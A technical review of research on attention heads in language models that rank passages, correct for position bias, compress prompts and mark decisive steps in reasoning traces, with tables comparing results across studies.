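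They then re-ranked 40 passages per query on fifteen BEIR datasets. The contrastive heads beat eight query-focused heads by 0.8 points of nDCG@10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 in Granite-3.2-8B, 2.0 in Mistral-7B and 3.8 in Qwen3-4B. Much of the gain comes from Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many near-duplicates. Quora accounts for more than half of the average gain in Llama and about a third in Qwen3-4B, where the Quora score rose from 61.0 to 81.2.

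The gains also depend on the temperature, which Tran and colleagues tuned on separate questions. At $t = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, Llama's result on Quora falls from 82.3 to 74.5, about the same as with query-focused heads, and its average lead shrinks to roughly 0.3. In Mistral, the lead disappears at $t = 0.1$. This is probably because most attention sums are far below 0.1 with 50 passages, so at that temperature the formula ranks heads by little more than the difference between right and wrong passages. Mistral did about as badly when the researchers used that difference alone as the score.

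A later comparison only partly confirms the advantage. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, tested both kinds of head on BEIR and on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning. The table shows nDCG@10 scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Query-focused heads | Contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|
| BEIR, Tran and colleagues | 51.3 | 52.1 |
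| BEIR, Tian and colleagues | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| BRIGHT, Tran and colleagues | 24.2 | 25.5 |
| BRIGHT, Tian and colleagues | 18.1 | 19.5 |

The two studies agree on BRIGHT but not on BEIR. Tian and colleagues left out Quora, the dataset that favours contrastive heads most, but this can explain at most part of the disagreement, because the results also differ on Natural Questions alone. There, the two kinds of head were almost equal in the first study (63.0 and 63.2) and 4.6 points apart in the second. The second study also re-ranked 200 passages instead of 40. The first used only eight query-focused heads, half as many as Zhang and colleagues recommend for a model of this size, which may have put those heads at a disadvantage. Contrastive selection seems to help when the wrong passages closely resemble the right one, but it is not clearly better in general.

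### Different heads for different questions

If the best heads vary between datasets, they may also vary between questions. Tian and colleagues trained a small router model to choose heads for each query. They first ranked passages with each head on its own and kept the best 64 heads. For each training query, they then built a combination by repeatedly adding the head that improved the ranking most, stopping at eight heads or when no addition helped. Finally, they tried swapping single heads. The router learned to predict these combinations from the language model's hidden states for the query.

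The router improved only slightly on fixed heads, beating the query-focused heads by 0.5 to 1.0 points across four models on BEIR and the contrastive heads by 0.3 to 0.6 on BRIGHT. On coding and mathematics questions it often did worse than the contrastive heads, perhaps because its training queries came from ordinary web search. A few fixed heads seem to achieve most of the performance that any combination can. The results are weak evidence that different questions need different heads, since the router also had more training data than the methods it beat.

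### Attention from a chain of reasoning

A question often lacks the words needed to find its answer. If somebody asks where the captain of the grounded ferry was born, the passage with the answer may mention the captain's name but not the ferry. In *RE³RANK*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model first write out its reasoning about the question and 50 candidate passages. A second copy of the model reads the same input followed by this reasoning, and the researchers measure how much the reasoning tokens attend to each passage. Once the reasoning has named the captain, its tokens can attend to the passage about that person.

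They scored heads on 800 examples, using the same kind of score as Zhang and colleagues, and kept just two. The table shows averages over nine test sets for Qwen3-4B. In the trained versions, the researchers adjusted the models' weights to improve the ranking.

| Source of the attention | Recall@3, untrained | Recall@3, trained | nDCG@10, untrained | nDCG@10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 69.2 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
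| Reasoning | 71.7 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

Using the reasoning adds about 2.6 points of recall with or without training. Training adds about 5 points but changes the model, so only the untrained results show where the original network represents relevance. The full system gained most over QRRanker, a trained ranker that relies on attention from the question, where a question had many relevant passages. Across the nine test sets, the gain in nDCG@10 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the average number of relevant passages.

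These heads may be linking repeated words rather than detecting relevance. The model writes its reasoning after reading the candidate passages, and it probably discusses or quotes the ones it has selected. A head that links repeated words would then attend to those passages, even if the selection happened elsewhere in the network. Removing names and quotations from the reasoning and ranking the passages again would test this.

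Yan and colleagues also examined why two heads are enough. The best head in Qwen3-4B put 55% of the relevant passages in its top three. An equally accurate head with independent mistakes would find about 55% of the passages that the best head missed. The other heads found only 8–9% of them, while the search model that had supplied the candidates found 24%. So the good heads mostly find the same passages. Adding up the scores of 16 heads instead of two lowered recall@3 by 1.4 points, and using 64 heads lowered it by 4.4.

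### Where the heads lie

Tran and colleagues list the eight best heads of each kind in two models with 32 layers.

| Model | Kind of head | Layers of the top eight | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying | 5, 8, 15, 16, 16, 16, 24, 27 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Query-focused | 13, 13, 14, 14, 14, 16, 17, 20 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive | 8, 13, 13, 13, 13, 14, 14, 14 | 12.8 |
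| Mistral-7B | Copying | 12, 12, 18, 18, 18, 18, 28, 30 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Query-focused | 15, 16, 16, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Contrastive | 9, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 16, 18 | 14.0 |

The heads that respond to the question cluster in the middle layers, while the copying heads are the most scattered, with some near the output. In Llama, three heads in layers 13 and 14 rank at the top of both the query-focused and the contrastive lists, and no contrastive head is among the top eight copying heads. This is consistent with middle layers locating a passage and some later heads copying from it, though the lists alone can't show that one group passes information to the other.

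The pattern is similar in other models. The two heads that Yan and colleagues selected in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, are in layers 21 and 23. Tian and colleagues averaged all heads in layers 7 to 12 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, and on some datasets this did better than the selected heads. The exact choice of heads may therefore matter less than the layers they come from.

Tran and colleagues also removed the second half of the layers from Llama and Mistral. Ranking with the contrastive heads stayed almost as good and used about 40% less memory. They conclude that many later layers contribute little to re-ranking. But each layer in these models receives input only from earlier layers, so removing later layers cannot change the attention weights of earlier heads. All eight contrastive heads in Llama are in the half that remained. The result is useful to engineers and confirms where the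 heads are, but the later layers may still be essential for using a located passage to produce an answer.

### Subtracting the effect of position

Attention from the end of the prompt avoids the slope that the causal mask creates, but it still depends on position. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B a question and 20 passages and averaged its attention over all layers and heads as it began to answer. Passages at the beginning and end got more attention than those in the middle, even when the researchers shuffled the passages. Attention sinks near the start may cause part of this effect.

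The researchers treat the attention that passage $x$ receives in position $k$ as the sum of its relevance $r(x)$, a position bias $b(k)$ and some noise:

$$A(x,k) = r(x) + b(k) + \varepsilon.$$

To measure the bias, they put the same meaningless dummy passage in each position in turn. Its relevance is constant, so any change in its attention must come from the position. Ignoring the noise, subtraction removes the bias:

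$$A(x,k) - A(x_{\text{dummy}},k) = r(x) - r(x_{\text{dummy}}).$$

The dummy's relevance is the same for all passages and doesn't affect their order.

Suppose the question is again how experienced the captain was, and three passages receive the following attention, in arbitrary units:

| Position | Subject of the passage | Attention | Dummy in the same position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
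| 1 | The grounding | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | The captain's career | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | The ferry timetable | 75 | 70 | 5 |

The passage about the captain's career ranks last by raw attention. But it received twice as much attention as a dummy in the same place, while the timetable received hardly more than a dummy. Subtracting the dummy's attention from each passage's moves the one about the captain to first.

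The method assumes that the attention a passage receives is the sum of an effect of its relevance and an effect of its position. This is a rough approximation. When Hsieh and colleagues tested it on 100 questions, a passage that drew more attention than another in one position also did so in a different position 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference in attention between two passages had a rank correlation of 0.76 across positions.

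It still worked well when the relevant passage was in the middle, the hardest position. The table shows recall@3 on Natural Questions, with the value for a random order added.

| Method | 10 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raw attention | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model whether each passage is relevant | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| How likely the model finds the question, given the passage | 0.69 | 0.58 |
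| Attention minus the dummy's attention | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Raw attention was barely better than chance, so position had hidden most of its information about relevance. The method requires an extra run of the model for every position.

The "N/A" subtraction that Zhang and colleagues use takes less compute because it needs only one extra run. It replaces the question and keeps the passages, whereas the dummy method replaces a passage. It therefore also corrects for other features that make a passage attract attention, such as its length. Tran and colleagues tested this on more than 4,000 cases in which the longest wrong passage was at least five times as long as the right one. When they averaged all of Llama's heads, the right passage outscored the long one in 31% of cases without the correction and 59% with it. For the contrastive heads, the figures were 58% and 69%, so selecting heads had already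 removed part of the bias.

*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2027) tested a related correction in dense retrieval, where a model compresses each passage into one vector and compares it with the query's vector. The study used models that read this vector from a single token. In many such models, that token attends mostly to the start of the passage. The researchers divided each passage into blocks of 128 tokens and shifted the token's attention towards equal shares for all blocks. They did not use a dummy or estimate relevance, so the study doesn't test the additive formula itself.

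Michail and colleagues found that removing all of the position bias can make retrieval worse overall. For the model bge-m3, nDCG@10 was 88.8 when the answer was in the first third of a passage and 71.9 when it was in the last third. Moving the attention halfway towards equal shares in the upper half of the layers changed these scores to 86.6 and 75.5, and raised the harmonic mean over the three thirds from 79.1 to 80.6. Full equalisation brought the scores for the first and last thirds to about 77, but the mean fell to 78.2. They then applied the halfway setting to a test in ten languages. The results depended less on position for both models tested, and overall accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +2.3 points. Writers often put important content first, so some preference for the start is probably justified.

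### Does the model rely on these heads?

Good re-ranking shows that attention contains information about relevance, but the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B five chapters chosen by its own heads. These selections included 94.6% of the relevant chapters, but the model judged only 24.4% of the CLIPPER claims correctly, slightly fewer than with the whole book (25.2%). The 70B model, with 98.2% of the relevant chapters, judged 74.1% correctly. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to write out a ranking of all the passages in a chat history at once, recall@5 was 2.1%, compared with 85.6% from the attention of its selected heads.

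For the 70B model, keeping only the three best chapters raised accuracy on CLIPPER from 63.9% to 76.7%. This also suggests that the model does not make full use of what these heads locate, since removing the other chapters should otherwise have helped less. However, part of the gain may come from the shorter text.

In a direct test, Zhang and colleagues switched off the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, and repeated the hidden-statement test. The model failed almost completely, whereas switching off the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. Only eight heads were in both groups. The result is surprising because the copying heads were identified using this same test, while the query-focused heads were identified using questions about chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 16 query-focused heads also did more damage than removing 16 copying heads, but the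 difference was smaller when 32 of each were removed.

The experiment shows that the model needs these heads, as a group, to find a hidden statement, but not that finding passages is all they do. Removing 32 heads from the middle layers might also damage the model's ability to interpret the question or write an answer. One useful control would be to switch off the same heads and ask questions the model can answer from memory. If it still answered those, the damage would be specific to reading from the text. Another would be to remove 32 other heads from the same layers.

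The ablation also doesn't show whether the heads matter for ordinary documents, where a model can often piece together an answer from several passages. The studies of contrastive, query-dependent and reasoning-conditioned heads measured how well attention ranks passages but didn't test how removing those heads changes the model's answers.

Hsieh and colleagues instead rescaled attention to follow their estimates of relevance. When the relevant passage was in the middle, the models' accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Attention to passages therefore affects answers, but the researchers did not single out any group of heads, so the gain can't be attributed to the heads that rank passages best.

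## Combining all heads into one sentence score

Methods that rely on a few selected heads discard any information in the others. In *Sentinel*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept all the heads and trained a small classifier to weight each one. The method shortens long texts before a language model answers a question about them. A small model reads the text and the question, the classifier scores each sentence using that model's attention, and a second model answers from the highest-scoring sentences. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, this cut prompts from about 10,300 tokens to about 1,900.

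The same set-up can test which heads represent importance. If the classifier's answers get worse when it can use only some of the heads, the missing heads probably carried information about which sentences matter.

### From attention to a score

Sentinel uses the attention at the last position of the prompt, just before the small model would start to answer, so the causal mask doesn't favour early sentences. For sentence $s_i$ and head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the feature is

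$$v_i^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{|s_i|} \sum_{j \in s_i} \frac{a_{T,j}^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{m \in C} a_{T,m}^{\ell,h}}.$$

Here $T$ is the last position, $C$ is the set of tokens in the text, and $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. The fraction is a token's share of the attention the head gives to the text, excluding the question and instructions. Averaging over the sentence keeps long sentences from scoring high just because they are long.

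The default small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 24 layers with 14 heads each, so every sentence has 336 features. Logistic regression turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma(w \cdot v_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing by the attention to the text amplifies heads that barely attend to the text. If a head gives 98% of its attention to a sink outside the text and 2% to the text, the division multiplies that 2% by fifty. The head then looks as active as any other, and the classifier has to learn to ignore it.

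Suppose the ferry story has three sentences of ten tokens each, and the question is how experienced the captain was. The table uses three heads to score two of the sentences. The negative weight is Sentinel's learned weight for head 1 in layer 11. The other weights, the features and the constant $b = -2$ are invented.

| Head | Weight | Feature, captain's career | Weight × feature | Feature, the grounding | Weight × feature |
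|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.06 | 2.40 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| B | 25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| C | −13.16 | 0.01 | −0.13 | 0.07 | −0.92 |
| Sum, including $b$ | | | 1.27 | | −1.37 |
| Score | | | 0.78 | | 0.20 |

Without head C, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.39. The negative head hardly changes the score of the sentence about the captain's career, but it lowers the score of the one about the grounding. Sentinel then keeps the highest-scoring sentences up to a limit, such as 2,000 tokens. The selection depends only on how the sentences rank by score, so $b$ doesn't affect it.

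### What the classifier learns from

The training data are 3,000 English questions with annotated answers. For each question, the researchers took one sentence that contains the answer as a positive example and another sentence from the same text as a negative one.

They used only questions that the model answered wrongly without the text and correctly with it. If a model already knows the capital of Norway, it can answer without using the sentence that names it, so its attention would be a misleading example. The filter shows that the model needed the text, but not which sentence it used. When a question requires facts from several places, a sentence that supplies a necessary fact can still count as negative if the answer is elsewhere.

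The researchers also shuffled the sentences within each passage during training. Otherwise the classifier could have learned to favour heads that attend to the positions where answers usually appear.

The features record how much attention a sentence gets, not which words it contains, so the classifier can't memorise words as easily as a probe on hidden states can. *Lookback Lens* (2024) had already found a similar advantage with a linear classifier that detects statements unsupported by the source text. Its features measure how much of each head's attention goes to the source rather than to words the model has generated. It did slightly better than a classifier trained on hidden states, which overfitted its training data and got substantially worse on new tasks.

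### Which heads are needed

The latest version of the Sentinel paper compares several ways to select sentences on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks.

| How the sentences were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| All layers | 35.87 |
| Retrieval heads | 35.04 |
| Fourteen selected heads | 34.82 |
| Last layer only | 34.47 |
| Raw attention, without learned weights | 28.72 |
| No selection (full text) | 36.27 |

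Using all its heads, Sentinel scores within 0.4 points of the full text. Raw attention scores 7.55 points below the full text, although it comes from the same kind of data. With learned weights for its heads, the last layer alone scores 5.75 points higher than raw attention. In this test, therefore, how the heads are combined matters much more than which layers they come from.

Zhang, Li and colleagues selected fourteen heads, as many as one layer contains, using a procedure that favours heads that predict the labels well but overlap little with each other. These heads outperform the last layer by only 0.35 points. That difference is too small to interpret, because in the first version of the paper, training on 500 questions instead of 3,000 raised the average by half a point.

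The first version also measured how well the classifier recognises the labelled sentences, using AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The last layer was clearly worse, at 0.912, compared with 0.970 for all layers and 0.966 for the selected heads. It therefore ranks a negative example above a positive one about three times as often as all layers together (8.8% against 3.0%). Much of this difference doesn't show in the second model's answers, perhaps because a limit of 2,000 tokens leaves room for the right sentence even when it ranks tenth.

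Retrieval heads, which copy from a hidden statement, do about as well as the 14 selected heads. Five of Sentinel's top 14 heads are also retrieval heads. If the list of retrieval heads is about as long, this overlap is very unlikely to be chance, since two random lists of 14 out of 336 heads would share 0.6 on average. But the other nine are not retrieval heads, which suggests that a head can be informative about a sentence without copying from it.

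### Heads that count against a sentence

Setting all negative weights to zero lowered the average by 1.16 points, about as much as using only the fourteen selected heads. Earlier work scored passages for ranking by adding up the attention of the chosen heads, so those scores could not use the information that negative weights capture.

A head can have a negative weight because it corrects another head, and not only because it attends to unimportant sentences. If head A responds to relevance and position, while head C responds only to position, subtracting C corrects A for position, much as the dummy passage does in *Found in the Middle*. A signed classifier can make this correction with the heads it already has, without running the model again. Head C could also respond to something other than position, such as names, punctuation or passages that resemble the question without answering it.

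The loss of 1.16 points may overstate how much negative weights are needed. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so the positive weights depend on the negative ones. A classifier trained from the start with only positive weights could lose fewer points.

### The same text with a different question

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested Sentinel with different instructions on the same text. They had it select sentences for the original question, for another question about the same document, or for a generic instruction to summarise. They then measured how well the selected sentences served to answer the original question, using F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one.

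| Instruction used to select sentences | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| The right question | 29.62 |
| Another question on the same document | 6.92 |
| Generic summary instruction | 3.16 |

The large drop in scores shows that Sentinel's selection depends on the question. If it mainly picked sentences near the start or with many names, it would pick much the same ones under all three instructions, and the scores would be similar. The heads that match summary importance have not passed a test like this.

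The result is also evidence against attention containing one general ranking of the text that the question only slightly adjusts. If attention contained such a ranking, the sentences chosen for a different question should often have included the answer to the original one. The scores of 6.92 and 3.16 look more like those of a model given no useful text. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.72 on single-document questions without any text, though the mix of questions was different.

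A general signal could still exist elsewhere. The classifier learned its weights only from questions, so it may give little weight to heads that respond to what matters for a summary. Many questions also ask for details that a good summary leaves out, like the year the captain started on the route. We would therefore expect a low score after a summary instruction even if the network ranks content for summaries very well.

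One could settle this by training a second classifier on the same 336 features, with sentence scores taken from the model's own summaries. If both classifiers gave high weights to the same heads, the network might use one mechanism for both tasks, even though it ranks the sentences differently in each. If the weights were unrelated, the network would probably use mostly different mechanisms for summary importance and relevance to a question.

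### Eight heads that select tokens

A related method uses far fewer heads and needs no training. In *Efficient Prompt Compression with Evaluator Heads for Long-Context Transformer Inference*, Fei, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose attention picks out the tokens most needed for an answer. They used a hidden-statement test, measured each head's attention from the last token to the statement, and kept the strongest heads of the best layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, these "evaluator heads" are eight heads in layer 13 of 32. Heads that respond strongly to the hidden statement are concentrated in the middle layers, near the same model's query-focused and contrastive heads.

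The method, called EHPC, compresses a prompt by scoring each token by the attention it receives in these heads. It smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that it keeps short stretches of text and not just isolated words. This first pass takes little compute because the model runs only up to the layer with the evaluator heads. The model then processes the selected tokens in full.

EHPC outperformed earlier prompt compression methods. It was competitive with methods that delete entries from the KV cache, but did worse than those methods on code and on tasks that give the model a few worked examples. Choosing separate heads for each kind of task did not clearly improve results. The same few heads can apparently serve many tasks, which fits the query test, since a fixed set of heads can produce a different ranking for each question.

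For a user who already runs Llama-3.1-8B, weighting eight heads equally is simpler than training a classifier and may work as well. Equal performance wouldn't show that Sentinel's other heads are redundant, because the two methods also differ in the size of the model that reads the text and in what they select. The eight-head method can keep a single token that carries the answer, such as "1998", while Sentinel keeps or drops whole sentences, which remain readable.

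### Useful sentences are indirect evidence

All these comparisons evaluate attention by measuring how well a model answers from the remaining text. This is a reasonable test of a compression method, but it gives little direct evidence about the computation inside the network. In Sentinel, a small model supplies the attention and another model writes the answer. If the second model answers well, the selected sentences contained the information it needed, but the small model's own answer might not have depended on them.

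An earlier version of the paper shows how much other factors affect the score. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and it received at most 2,000 tokens of text in every row except the last.

| Text given to the second model | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries for a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.72 | 22.26 | 16.46 |
| Random sentences | 28.22 | 30.68 | 20.33 |
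| Raw attention | 34.92 | 38.96 | 21.32 |
| Sentinel | 37.73 | 46.16 | 23.03 |
| Full text | 38.84 | 44.74 | 22.76 |

For summaries, random sentences come within 2.5 points of the full text, so this task barely distinguishes a good selection from a bad one. For questions on several documents, Sentinel scores higher than the full text, so part of its score comes from removing distracting text. In the first version, Sentinel's lead over raw attention fell from 6.3 points when both kept 10% of the text to 0.5 points when both kept half.

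At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the small Qwen models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, had 63–70% of their selected sentences in common, far more than random selections would. This makes it less likely that the signal is specific to one model. But the three classifiers learned from the same kind of labels, so their selections could overlap because they had all learned to find answers.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trained a similar set of weights on a more direct target. Their method, AT2, also learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for every head and scores a part $s$ of the text by

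$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that $s$ receives while the model writes its answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. But the coefficients don't come from annotated answers. The researchers removed random parts of the text, recorded how the probability of the model's original answer changed, and fitted the coefficients to predict these changes.

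AT2's scores were tested in the same way, by removing the $k$ highest-scoring parts and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the answer. If removing one sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.06, its log-probability drops by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new answer, and it was several times more efficient. The test works even when the answer is wrong, because it measures what the model relied on.

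AT2's coefficients therefore show which heads' attention predicts how much the model depends on a passage, while Sentinel's show which heads' attention predicts whether a passage contains the annotated answer. Fitting both to the same model and questions would show how much these two sets of heads overlap. Even AT2 intervenes only on the text, so a head with a large coefficient may only attend to the passage the model depends on, while other heads carry the passage's content to the answer.

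## Heads that attend to the decisive steps of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. Most of the text they draw on is then their own, so nobody can mark the important passages in advance. Researchers can instead have the model replace a sentence with a different one and check whether it still reaches the same answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured importance this way in *Thought Anchors* and also found attention heads that concentrate on a few sentences. These sentences influence the later text more than others do, but the link is weak, and the researchers did not measure how well the heads' attention matches a sentence's effect on the final answer.

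### Replacing a sentence and starting again

The study used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers, on ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. For each problem the researchers took one trace with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces average 144 sentences.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. A sentence counts as important if the answers change after it. By this measure, calculations matter most. But the method misses a sentence that starts a long calculation, because the model can't give the right answer until the calculation is done.

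Counterfactual importance avoids this by letting the model finish:

1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence $S_i$, have the model complete it 100 times, and record the final answers $A$.
2. Cut the trace just before $S_i$, have the model write a new sentence $T_i$ and continue to the end, again 100 times, and record the answers $A'$.
3. Discard the runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. The researchers turned sentences into vectors and kept only replacements with a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median.
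4. Measure how far the two sets of answers differ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Suppose 70% of the runs with the sentence end in the right answer and 30% end in one wrong answer. Without the sentence, 40% end in the right answer and 60% in the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then $0.4 \ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.6 \ln(0.6/0.3)$, or about 0.19.

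The third step matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and keeping those runs would mean comparing the sentence with itself. But this sometimes leaves few runs. With two possible answers, a sentence that has no effect still shows an average divergence of about 0.055 by chance when ten runs are left, and about 0.015 when 50 are. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten runs are unreliable.

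Sentences that plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between planning and calculating, because it inflates the scores of calculations more. The model usually produces much the same calculation when it writes the sentence again, which leaves fewer usable runs and makes the scores more prone to this inflation.

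A necessary calculation can have a low counterfactual importance score. Once the model has decided to multiply two numbers, it will probably multiply them however it phrases the next sentence. Counterfactual importance therefore gives a high score to the sentence where the model chose its method, while forced answering gives one to the sentence where the result appears.

Planning may also matter less outside mathematics. In a five-day project in 2026, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had models judge invented criminal cases. They resampled traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 cases in which the verdict varied between runs. Most of the decisive sentences recalled facts of the case. Such sentences were also very common in the traces, which may partly explain why they made up most of the decisive ones.

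### Counting the digits of 66666

Bogdan and colleagues work through one problem in detail: how many binary digits, or bits, does the base-16 number 66666 have? The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2–11 | Five digits with four bits each make 20 bits |
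| 12 | It should check this, perhaps for a leading zero |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal |
| 14–33 | The number is 419,430 in decimal |
| 34–41 | This lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it needs 19 bits |
| 42–45 | The two answers conflict |
| 46–63 | The same calculation again, with the same result |
| 64–73 | Leading zeros may be the reason, but which answer is correct? |

The share of completions that end in the right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering at that point does not reveal the jump, because the model has not yet done the conversion and still answers wrongly.

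The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that proposed converting the first few digits to binary. Of the two that led to the right answer, one proposed converting the number "to decimal first" and the other proposed converting it "step by step". The first is almost a paraphrase of sentence 13, and the similarity filter is meant to remove such replacements.

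### How the heads are found

To find heads that focus on particular sentences, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention weights over all token pairs between two sentences. For each sentence, they then averaged the attention it receives from sentences at least four places later. This gap keeps attention between neighbouring sentences from dominating the result.

A head that concentrates on a few sentences produces many low values and a few very high ones. The researchers measured this with kurtosis. If $x_j$ is the attention that sentence $j$ receives, $\bar{x}$ the average and $n$ the number of sentences, then

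$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power gives extreme values a large influence. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences, and a head divides its attention equally among some of them and gives none to the rest. The kurtosis is about 98 if one sentence receives all the attention, about 8 if ten sentences share it, and 1 if fifty do. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest average kurtosis "receiver heads".

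This definition doesn't use importance scores, so a match with importance can't come from choosing the heads that fit best. But kurtosis depends only on the shape of the distribution, not the amount of attention. A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink in the prompt, and the tiny remainder to a few sentences of the trace, can still qualify.

The heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half, so being a receiver head is a fairly stable property. The top 16 heads also tend to focus on the same sentences. Their scores for the sentences of a trace correlated at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. The difference is modest, and the 0.45 suggests that heads in general focus on some of the same sentences.

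Position could explain part of that preference, because the causal mask favours early sentences here too. If a head attended evenly to all earlier sentences in a trace of 144 sentences, sentence 10 would receive on average 1.8% of the attention from the later sentences counted in its score, and sentence 100 would receive 0.8%. Real heads also favour recent text, which raises the scores of sentences near the end. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and found no sign that they invalidate the results, but they corrected for them only by leaving out close neighbours.

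Much of what the heads pick out doesn't depend on the model having learned to reason in this style. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) took 128 mathematics traces written by a 7-billion-parameter model and had both that model and Llama-3.2-3B read them. They then ranked the sentences by the attention they received from each model's receiver heads. The two rankings correlated at 0.70 before the Llama model had trained on any of the first model's traces, and at 0.78 afterwards. Most of the agreement must therefore come from features that both models already responded to, such as wording or position.

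Bogdan and colleagues similarly compared R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with the base version of Qwen-14B. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model on the same test.

The Llama model also lacks the trend towards late layers that Bogdan and colleagues found in Qwen. On the court cases, however, JeaniceK and colleagues found most of the Llama model's receiver heads in layers 19–31 of 32. The two results may be compatible, because JeaniceK and colleagues looked only at the strongest heads, whereas Bogdan and colleagues looked for a trend across all heads.

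Not every head that attends to the reasoning is a receiver head. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined three distilled R1 models and found heads that attend strongly to the reasoning while the model writes its final answer. In the examples shown, their attention moves along the reasoning as the answer progresses, instead of returning to a few sentences. According to the paper, some heads in early layers may attend strongly to the reasoning only because it is long.

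### What a correlation of 0.22 tells us about one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues compared the heads' attention with each sentence's effect on later sentences, which they measured from the same runs. If a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears in 60% of the runs that keep $S_i$ and 35% of the runs that replace that sentence, the effect is 0.25. In a problem about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" increased the probability that the model would decide to go through its steps again by 0.32.

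They also measured a sentence's influence without generating new text. They blocked all attention to that sentence, in every head and layer, and recorded how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This attention suppression isolates the sentence's direct effect, while resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between.

| Comparison | Mean Spearman correlation |
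|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and effect on later sentences, by resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and effect on later sentences, by suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.30, so a link very probably exists in these traces. But it is too weak to tell us much about any single sentence, because differences in attention account for roughly 5% of the variation in the ranking by influence (0.22 squared is about 0.05).

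If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, the correlation implies that, of two sentences picked at random, the one with more attention is also the more influential one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, two or three of the 14 most attended would be among the 14 most influential, compared with one or two by chance.

Noise in the resampling makes the correlation look weaker than it is. But even if half of the variation in the influence scores were noise, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.31. Receiver heads therefore can't replace resampling, but they are useful for finding sentences worth testing, especially since reading attention takes far less compute than generating hundreds of completions.

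The evidence on final answers is less direct, because it only compares kinds of sentences. Sentences that plan or express doubt receive a lot of attention from receiver heads and have high counterfactual importance. Sentences that check earlier work receive just as much attention but have low counterfactual importance. So the heads seem to mark places where the model changes its approach or reviews its work, and only some of these determine the answer.

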